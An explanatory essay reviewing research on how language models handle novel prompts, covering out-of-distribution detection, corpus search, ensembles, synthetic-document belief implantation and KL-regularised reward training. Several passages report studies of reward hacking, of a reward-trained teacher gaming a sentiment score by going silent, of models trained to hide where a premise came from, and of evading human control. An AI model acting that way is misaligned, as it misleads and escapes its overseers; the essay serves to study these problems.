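Other critics doubt that a neural network infers hidden states backwards from text, which they consider far too strong an assumption. The usual reply is that nobody expects to find a literal diagram of the world inside the model, and that the picture is only an aid to thinking about what a good predictor would do. This reply is fair for familiar text, but it weakens the case for expecting sensible extrapolation to new prompts. That case relied on the model having learned causes and effects that still apply there, and a model that merely behaves like such a predictor on its training distribution could do anything elsewhere.

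Critics have also asked what happens when a prompt describes a better researcher than any who has ever lived. A model that imitates human thinking well in ordinary cases might not do so in this one, and two prompts that look equivalent to a person might produce completely different advice. Some supporters reply that their impression from using GPT-3 is that larger models depend less on the exact wording of a prompt.

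Larger models did not do steadily better in the test where van Adrichem and colleagues told models what year it was, though size may well help in general. Among Qwen 3.5 models, the tense changed correctly at 36% of target years with 2 billion parameters, 1% with 9 billion and 53% with 27 billion. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 40% with 4 billion parameters to 26% with 27 billion.

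## Can we tell when a prompt falls outside the training data?

We can sometimes tell, but the available methods are much better at catching odd wording or an unfamiliar kind of document than a strange situation described in ordinary prose. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. We can observe only a corpus drawn from the training distribution, not the full set of texts that the distribution could produce. The model's own probability for a prompt is an unreliable substitute, because the training loss barely constrains that probability when the prompt is rare.

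### Tokens that training barely touched

We can confirm that a model lacked training on a single token. Anyone with the corpus can count how often the token occurs. Each token also has its own weights, which show signs of missing training.

*Fishing for Magikarp*, introduced earlier for its garbled outputs, describes a method for finding such tokens without the corpus. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In many models, a training step adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token is in the text, apart from weight decay, which pulls embeddings towards zero. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks or keeps its small starting value. The method works like this:

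1. Rank all tokens by the size of their input embeddings. (For models that share embeddings between input and output, rank them by similarity to tokens known to be unused.)
2. Take the most suspicious 2%.
3. Give the model repetitive prompts that would make it repeat any normal token. If it never gives the suspicious token a probability of even 1%, count the token as under-trained.

Checking the ranking against real counts for the open model OLMo showed close agreement across ten orders of magnitude. Testing only 993 suspicious tokens also missed few cases, confirming 175, while testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191.

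The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on where the tokenizer came from. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, has 200 confirmed cases, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". The medium-sized GPT-2 has 49, and a Pythia model whose tokenizer came from the same corpus as its training text has 14.

Every token in the Lisbon report is well trained, but no weights belong specifically to the combination of a pension fund and an army, so nobody can check the weights to see whether training covered that combination.

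### The model's own probability

The test that takes the least compute for a whole prompt is to measure the model's average loss per token, or its perplexity, and flag the prompt if the result is higher than on familiar text. This assumes that models assign lower probability to unfamiliar text than to text like their training data.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model's loss can be a badly misleading guide to whether an input resembles its training data. An image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a loss of 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out photographs from the collection, but only 2.389 on photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained on. A dimension is one colour value of one pixel, and each image has 3,072 of them, so the loss was about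 3,300 bits per image lower on the house numbers. Two other kinds of image model also had a lower loss on the house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not have a lower loss on the animals and vehicles.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most likely when the foreign data is simpler than the training data. Something can be highly probable and still foreign. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with no tails, so 100 heads almost never happens. Anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

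*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, which flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. This caught several cases missed by checking only for low likelihood, but it cannot catch data from outside the training distribution whose likelihood is typical.

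Language models have a similar problem. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and used the perplexity of its summaries to detect articles from elsewhere. They report AUROC, which here is the probability that the summary of a randomly chosen article from elsewhere has higher perplexity than that of a randomly chosen BBC article. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like that is presumably easy to predict, so it would have low perplexity despite being a terrible summary.

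In theory, the best score is a ratio:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of familiar text and $p_{\text{out}}$ is that of foreign text. Dividing one by the other cancels whatever makes a text easy or hard to predict under both. But *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) points out that $p_{\text{out}}$ is hard to obtain, so researchers use stand-ins such as a general-purpose model. For prompts about situations nobody has described, it is unclear what the stand-in should be.

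Perplexity is more informative when the comparison is narrow. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) investigates why assistants give much less thorough answers when told to avoid commas or the word "the". Thorough answers that followed the restriction had a perplexity only 1.15 times that of normal answers under the Llama base model, and 1.51 times under Mistral's. This is decent evidence that the improbability of such wording was not the main cause for those two models.

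The same measurement would reveal little about the Lisbon report, because its wording is normal too. Suppose a 60-token news report averages 3 bits per token, and naming a pension fund instead of a caretaker government as the body taking over the state adds 15 bits to the total. The average rises to 3.25 bits, which a few unfamiliar surnames could also do. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) makes the more general point that likelihood depends on every feature of a text, background as well as meaning. An everyday event described in an unusual style could easily receive a lower likelihood than an unprecedented event described in standard news style.

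### Searching the corpus

If the corpus is public, why not just look? Speed is no longer an obstacle. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine for 5 trillion tokens of open text using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the tiny corpus "aabaca", the sorted list is:

> a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca

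All entries that start with a given string are next to each other, so counting the string only requires finding the first and last. The string "a" occurs four times and "ab" once. A lookup in a sorted list of a trillion entries takes about 40 comparisons, and the engine takes under 20 milliseconds on average to count a string in 1.4 trillion tokens.

The search results are hard to interpret because most long strings are missing from any corpus. Infini-gram reports that at a typical point in held-out text, only about the last six tokens occur together anywhere in a corpus of 360 billion tokens. It is therefore normal for a search to find no match for a longer prompt.

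Long matches are more informative because they rarely happen by chance. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the held-out documents they checked in the Pile shared a string of 50 tokens with the training set. For 2.4% of the documents, the whole text, or at least its first 1,000 tokens, appeared in the training set. So a held-out test set can contain text that the model has trained on.

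*OLMoTrace* applies this kind of search to a model's answers. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, meaning those with the lowest probability if each token's overall frequency is multiplied together.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
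4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the prompt and answer.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to find the stretches and retrieve the documents from the full 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The developers warn that a matching document is not necessarily a cause of the answer. It may not even be about the same thing. The software developer Simon Willison tried the tool on an Olmo 3 answer about himself and found that the documents matched phrases in the answer but had nothing to do with him.

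The opposite mistake, missing a real source, is more serious for anyone checking whether a prompt is new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone had renamed its variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's. Each renamed variable breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

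Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for texts that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words, such as two differently written tasks about flattening a nested list. They turned each text into a list of numbers, found the closest matches and had another model judge whether these were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder problems from the website Codeforces. No standard filter for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

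These duplicates can affect a model's accuracy. In one experiment, training on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that were only close to the questions in the numerical search made almost no difference. So a search for a prompt's exact wording can miss text that contains the same idea, and finding text on a similar topic doesn't show that the idea is there.

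Searches that allow inexact matches find slightly more. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows words to be swapped for similar ones, added or left out, and can still search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. In a sample of 2,564 benchmark questions, exact search flagged 338 as present in the corpus. The soft search flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real matches. One was a puzzle about two numbers that add up to 25, which appeared in the corpus with 139 in place of 25. But the method compares word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", let alone a prompt about a pension fund running Portugal with a text about a railway company running Denmark.

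Another approach replaces matching with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using them to trace where a model's social reasoning comes from. The OLMoTrace developers considered the technique too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

### Distance inside the network

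A model's internal activations reflect more than exact wording, so they might show that a prompt is unlike anything familiar. Ren and colleagues' version works as follows. They average a text's activations in the last layer into one vector $z$. From many familiar texts, they compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The warning score is the Mahalanobis distance:

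$$(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

This is the squared distance from the mean, with less weight given to directions in which familiar texts vary a lot. Ren and colleagues improve on it with the relative distance, which subtracts the same quantity calculated for a broad collection of web text. The table shows the AUROC for their summarisation model (the first three rows) and a translation model. All scores are calculated from the models' outputs.

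| Foreign text | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Software texts | 0.343 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

Distance from the training data was a much better indicator than perplexity that a text fell outside that data, except on the legal texts, where no method tested did better than chance. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why the methods failed to identify them as outside it.

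Averaging activations across tokens can also hide differences between texts. If one text's tokens have activations of +1 and −1 in equal numbers and another's are all 0, both average to 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a similar example and replaces the plain average with a learned, weighted one.

The newest results are less encouraging. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used nine measurements of how a text's activations change from layer to layer, mainly in a small Qwen model. Each test treated one kind of text as familiar and another as foreign, whether or not pretraining had included the foreign kind. The first problem was that an existing score, adapted for input texts, mostly detected differences in length when separating spam from ordinary messages. Its AUROC was 0.919, but fell to 0.530 when the comparison used texts of similar length.

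The second problem remained after matching for length. A classifier trained on labelled examples could use the nine measurements to recognise hateful tweets, with an AUROC of 0.644. The distance score used the same measurements but got 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to rank the tweets in the wrong order.

This can happen because a group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of the group's own centre from that mean, plus the group's variance around its centre. Suppose the reference mean is 0, and new familiar texts have a centre of 0 and a variance of 9. Their average squared distance is 9. If foreign texts have a centre of 2 and a variance of 1, theirs is 4 + 1 = 5. The foreign texts are off-centre, but they vary so little that they are closer to the reference mean on this measure than the familiar texts are. The hateful tweets in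 Saghir's data had this pattern.

Artificially equalising the spread raised the score for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545 but lowered the score for spam from 0.742 to 0.636. This adjustment also required knowing which texts were foreign, so it can't be used as a fix. The reversals were modest and did not occur in every test, so distance isn't worthless. But we can't assume that distance works for a new kind of text without labelled examples of that kind, which are missing for a novel prompt.

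Base models pose an extra difficulty because their training data is already broad web text, which Ren and colleagues used as the background for their narrowly specialized models. The two distances would therefore nearly cancel for every prompt. News reports could be the reference instead, but the Lisbon report would probably be close to them, since it reads like one.

### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

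The remaining method is to train several models separately, as an ensemble, and see whether they agree. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), which reported the same failure with house numbers, proposed combining likelihood with the ensemble's uncertainty. As earlier sections described, models trained with different seeds often differ more on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement is a reasonable warning sign.

Agreement among the models in an ensemble is much weaker evidence that a prompt falls within the training data. The models share an architecture, a training method and a corpus, so they share an inductive bias. If training leads to one rule in 95% of runs and to an equally good rival in the other 5%, five runs will all follow the first rule 77% of the time, and their answers will give no sign of the rival. In an extreme case from Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, no seed learned the hierarchical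 rule, even though it fit the training data equally well.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deliberately look for different rules that fit the same training data. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can fit the labels by recognising either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, needs these labelled photographs and some unlabelled ones in which the combinations vary, such as cows on sand.

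1. Build one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction.
2. Train every head to label the training photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled photographs.
4. Ask a person to label a few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

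The quantity to minimise in steps 2 and 3 is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss of head $f_i$ on the labelled data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when one prediction gives no clue to the other. $R$ stops a head from giving the same answer to everything, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each term. Independence works better here than maximum disagreement. A head that always gave the opposite answer on new photographs would disagree completely while still looking only at the background.

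Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds, where all the waterbirds in the training set were over water and all the landbirds were over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better network raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 labels.

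Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use a related method to measure how underspecified a task is, meaning how loosely the data determines the model. They train models together and penalise any two that respond to the same small changes in an image. A second penalty keeps the models sensitive to changes that occur in real photographs. Without it, the models could avoid the first penalty just by reacting differently to meaningless pixel noise. The more models they can train this way without losing accuracy, the more underspecified the task is.

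For a novel prompt, the important question is whether the training data permits more than one answer, and these methods come closest to testing that. The other tests check whether the prompt looks unusual. The experiments used classifiers, though, and continuations of a news report are much harder to compare than labels. Reizinger and colleagues steered networks to learn opposite ways of finishing "abaa" with little change in loss, which is a small example of how this might work for text. For the Lisbon report, someone could train one copy of a base model to continue such prompts as news and another to continue them as satire, while both keep training on ordinary documents. If neither copy got worse at predicting those documents, the corpus would not have settled whether such prompts continue as news or satire.

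Training models to disagree will probably produce too many warnings. A large network can probably learn to treat almost any small group of prompts differently while fitting the training text almost as well, even if every normally trained model would continue those prompts in the same way. Models trained to disagree therefore tend to overstate the uncertainty about a prompt, while an ordinary ensemble tends to understate it.

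## Can training or prompting narrow down which hypothesis the model follows?

Training and prompting can both narrow down the hypothesis, but only by adding something the corpus lacks, such as a correct answer or a judgement about which rules are plausible. Researchers have tried some ways of doing this on large language models, while others exist only as theorems or proposals.

### Examples that separate the hypotheses

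The most direct way to narrow down the hypotheses is to train on text to which they assign different probabilities. In an earlier example, a 60-bit hypothesis always finished with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, while a 63-bit one did the same except that it stopped immediately after a misplaced *a*. Adding "abaabb" to the corpus eliminates the 63-bit hypothesis because it gives that text a probability of zero.

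The new text rules out few other hypotheses. For example, a rule that balances the letters after one misplaced run of *a*s but stops balancing them after two would still fit. Adding this text also changes the language, so a model trained on it will occasionally write a misplaced *a*.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, recommends training AI systems on edge cases, including decisions about whether to evade human control. For example, if a network has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases, but a fork with six lies beyond them, and people might not even agree that it is a fork. The essay also warns that the extra examples could backfire if they conflict with the rest of training, because a model that reasons well might conclude that they misdescribe its goals. The essay reports no experiments of its own.

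Developers could decide that reports dated after the end of the corpus, like the Lisbon report, should read as news, and train the model on a few thousand examples written that way. This would probably get the model to write the report as news, but it couldn't teach the model who commands the army, because the people writing the examples don't know either.

### Putting the premise into the corpus

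Another option is to make the strange premise familiar. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers train a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, mostly on an assistant version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they did the following:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
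2. Have another model invent kinds of documents that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, and write 40,000 of them.
3. Mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on the mixture by next-token prediction.

The researchers then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks and whether it stuck to it when challenged. In a separate test on a smaller model, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to distinguish the implanted claims from true ones.

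| Kind of false claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Mostly |
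| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Mostly |

The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. So a model can use an implausible premise in one setting and reject it in another.

Prompting worked less well. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim and kept the most effective. The prompted model used the claims in related tasks, but often abandoned them when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them. This weakness may matter less for a base model continuing a document such as a news report, which rarely includes a challenge to its own first sentence.

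A premise also has consequences that someone has to work out. Slocum and colleagues ask, for example, whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of a year, and they wrote long descriptions partly to settle such questions. The model that writes the documents fills in whatever a description omits, so training on them may only replace one model's guess with another's. A corpus about Portugal's pension fund would contain a confident answer about the army, but that answer would be no better founded than the trained model's original guess.

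The variety of the documents mattered too. Models trained on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions that tested how well the claim fitted with the model's other knowledge.

### Do implanted premises guide later learning?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a model can pass tests like these and still generalize as though the documents had changed little. Their experiment was on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. Models that learn to reward hack can also start to behave badly on unrelated tasks.

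They trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning. They then rewarded it for solving coding problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating. The resulting models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had the same reward training without the documents, so the documents apparently made things worse. Stating in the prompt during reward training that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

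A second set of documents worked as intended, linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Models that then learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one.

They used one model and one set of tasks, and they acknowledge that a larger or better-designed corpus might succeed. If the distinction holds, the Lisbon premise is a mixed case, because documents could readily teach the model to associate pension funds with armies, but its existing association between armies and governments might persist.

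*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists other known drawbacks of training on a narrow set of documents. This training leaves easily detectable traces in a model's internal activity and can damage the model's abilities.

### One model for any premise

Running this training for every new premise is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears inside a tag at the start of the prompt. Each training example was a synthetic document preceded by the claim it assumed. One claim was that a spacecraft found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to continue a text in light of the claim. They included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that a claim is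 false.

They tested the 8-billion-parameter model on new claims and counted a response as a success if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on a claim but nearly always cited the prompt.

This is among the most promising results for novel prompts because the model had not trained on the test claims. However, the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the success rate was lower on claims from other sources. The model also yielded to repeated challenges more often than models trained on a single claim.

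The model did less well on events after the end of its training data. It tended to attribute them to the prompt, probably because that data didn't cover them. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, claims about such events were among the easiest to implant. A premise set in 2061 would be a claim of this kind.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. This raised its scores on several tests, but they caution that it may only have taught the model not to mention its source. To examine more than the model's wording, they decoded its internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". When the tag contained a false claim, the original model's decoded activity included many such terms, while the trained model's included about as few as for a true claim.

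In another result relevant to the choice between news and satire, models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. The model with the tag kept most of this ability. A model that accepts a premise only when the tag contains it may therefore be safer to use than one that has become generally worse at telling what is real.

### Labels for source and date

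The same idea underlies Hubinger and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, to label training texts with their true dates and web addresses. A prompt could then name the kind of source the user wants.

Some findings suggest that models learn little from a claim's source. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made no difference to how well models learned the false claims. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that models trained on documents repeatedly denying a claim still answered as if it were true, including when the documents were presented as fiction or as coming from a discredited website. After training on text about a sprint victory by the singer Ed Sheeran, models predicted that he would beat a reasonably fast amateur "by a massive margin". Even when the documents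 included specific corrections, such as the real winner's name, the average belief rate across six claims was 39.9%.

This also counts against training on synthetic documents, which may work partly because models neglect the context of their training text. According to a comment in a discussion of the finding, *Negation neglect*, the method is therefore less likely to keep working in future models.

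But these experiments measured which claims models treated as true. To be useful in a prompt, a label only has to change how a document continues, and some evidence suggests that labels can do this. Slocum and colleagues put an artificial marker at the start of each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict it. The marker made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations. Sutradhar and Roger tried three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). At the lowest rate, the model accepted a false claim only when it appeared in the tag.

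A label is still text, and it raises the same problem as a date in the prompt. The rules "labels give the date of writing" and "labels after 2026 mark works of fiction" fit a corpus that ends in 2026 equally well. Reserving a special token for labels would stop websites from forging them, but both rules would still fit the corpus.

### The husky on the snow

People usually find one of two such rules much more natural. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which explains an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes using that judgement in training. Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, and that some huskies in a second, unlabelled set stand on grass. A network could fit the labels with either of these rules:

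- A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf.
- A photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky.

Instead of letting the network's inductive bias decide, the method searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that also lead people to the right labels:

1. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to imitate their judgements.
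2. Ask people how likely each label is for a photograph, given the instructions, and train a model to imitate those judgements too.
3. Search for the instructions $z$ with the highest combined score:

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

4. Give the winning instructions to people, have them label some photographs from the second set, and train the final model on their answers.

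Here $x_i$ is a labelled photograph and $y_i$ is its label. The sum is the same for both husky rules because both fit every label. If people consider the wolf rule 100,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, the wolf rule is therefore preferred by that factor. The final model then trains on huskies on grass, so it never has to extrapolate to them.

In Goodman's terms, the method replaces the network's entrenched concepts with people's. For the Lisbon report, people could compare rules such as "continue later dates as news" and "treat later dates as fiction" and openly choose one, though reasonable people might disagree about which to choose.

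It is hard to find a form for $z$ that people can understand and that can hold everything a network could learn. Written instructions that captured everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and people may be unable to judge instructions about protein folding at all. The essay suggests using a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, but a network whose snow detector is labeled "husky" would fit the training photographs equally well. People would have to notice that the detector ignores ears and tails. The essay describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

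### Why staying close to a base model is weak protection

When developers reward a model for good answers, they usually also penalise it for moving away from the base model, as mentioned earlier. One might hope that this keeps its behaviour familiar on new prompts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it gives little protection if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Their argument has four steps:

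1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people act, and an event that has never happened.
2. Construct a variant that agrees with the hypothesis until the event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward.
3. Suppose the variant's program is Δ bits longer, which covers a description of the event, the reward and a planning method. Its starting weight is then at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
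4. Both have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data changes this ratio.

The imitator must therefore assign some probability to reward-seeking behaviour after the event, even if the people it imitates would never act that way. A model trained for reward can seek out this behaviour and incur a total penalty of only about Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the behaviour has at least a billionth of the original hypothesis's weight. It would be very rare in random samples, but the total penalty for adopting it permanently is only about 21 nats. More data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple, previously unseen events keep occurring.

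Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the base model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a model trained for reward played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but it could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. It used much of this allowance at the start to switch to silence. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Once the silence was established, Mixtral predicted more of it, so staying silent added very little divergence.

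Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would stay silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". So the model had stayed close to Mixtral but had probably moved much further from real teachers. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose plain Mixtral as the teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

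The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. The silence in the experiment is a mild failure, and it was simple in its own right, whereas the behaviour in the proof is simple because it maximises reward. The experiment still shows how a small allowance can lead to a conversation that its supposed model would rarely have.

### Abstaining when hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is an imitator that keeps every credible hypothesis and trusts only what they all support. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. For each possible next action or word, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives:

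$$\nu_\alpha(x \mid \text{past}) = \min_{\nu \in \text{kept}} \nu(x \mid \text{past})$$

These probabilities can add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks for help.

Suppose two hypotheses about the Lisbon report remain. One assigns 90% to a sober next paragraph and 10% to a satirical one, while the other assigns 20% and 80%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each paragraph, 20% and 10%, and asks for help the remaining 70% of the time. On an ordinary news report, where both hypotheses might assign 95% and 5%, it never asks.

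If α is small enough, the true hypothesis very probably stays in the set forever. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would, so a penalty for diverging from the imitator restrains a model at least as well as a penalty for diverging from the people. Requests for help also become rare over time.

To be small enough for 99% confidence, α must be below a hundredth of the true hypothesis's starting weight. If that weight is $2^{-60}$, α must be below about $10^{-20}$, which could leave a great many hypotheses that disagree. Nobody knows how to run the method at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, because it can miss a credible hypothesis.

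In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to blocking dangerous actions. They imagine a committee whose members all have credible theories, one of which is true. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the risk of harm, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate.

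One test of the safeguard used a small game with ten options, where an unexpectedly large reward causes an explosion. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that averaged the theories. The calculation was feasible because the game had at most 1,024 theories to consider.

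Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an unsolved problem, because some simple theory may classify a harmless action as harmful no matter how much data there is. Their guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start.

Abstaining is useful when a system can stop and consult a supervisor. It is less useful for predicting what a research group will discover by 2045, because no supervisor would know the answer. It would still show the user that the training data did not determine the answer, which the user could not tell from an ordinary model's fluent continuation.

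### Predicting how a model will generalize

It would help to know in advance which hypothesis training will produce. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well training would implant a false claim from the probability that the original model gave to answers consistent with it. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The original model's rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Judging by those probabilities, a claim as improbable as the dissolution of Portugal should be harder to implant than one about a golfer's change of plans.

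Predicting the effects of a premise is harder than predicting whether a model will accept it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, every test of the model's attitude to reward hacking suggested the opposite of the effect that further training would have.

Researchers have also trained models to predict how fine-tuning on a set of examples would change their own answers. A model with 4 billion parameters did this better than simple baselines, for instance when predicting how training on bad career advice would affect its financial advice. People could probably have guessed most of those changes too. Researchers tried to test the method on surprising changes but couldn't, because the small models they used did not produce any.
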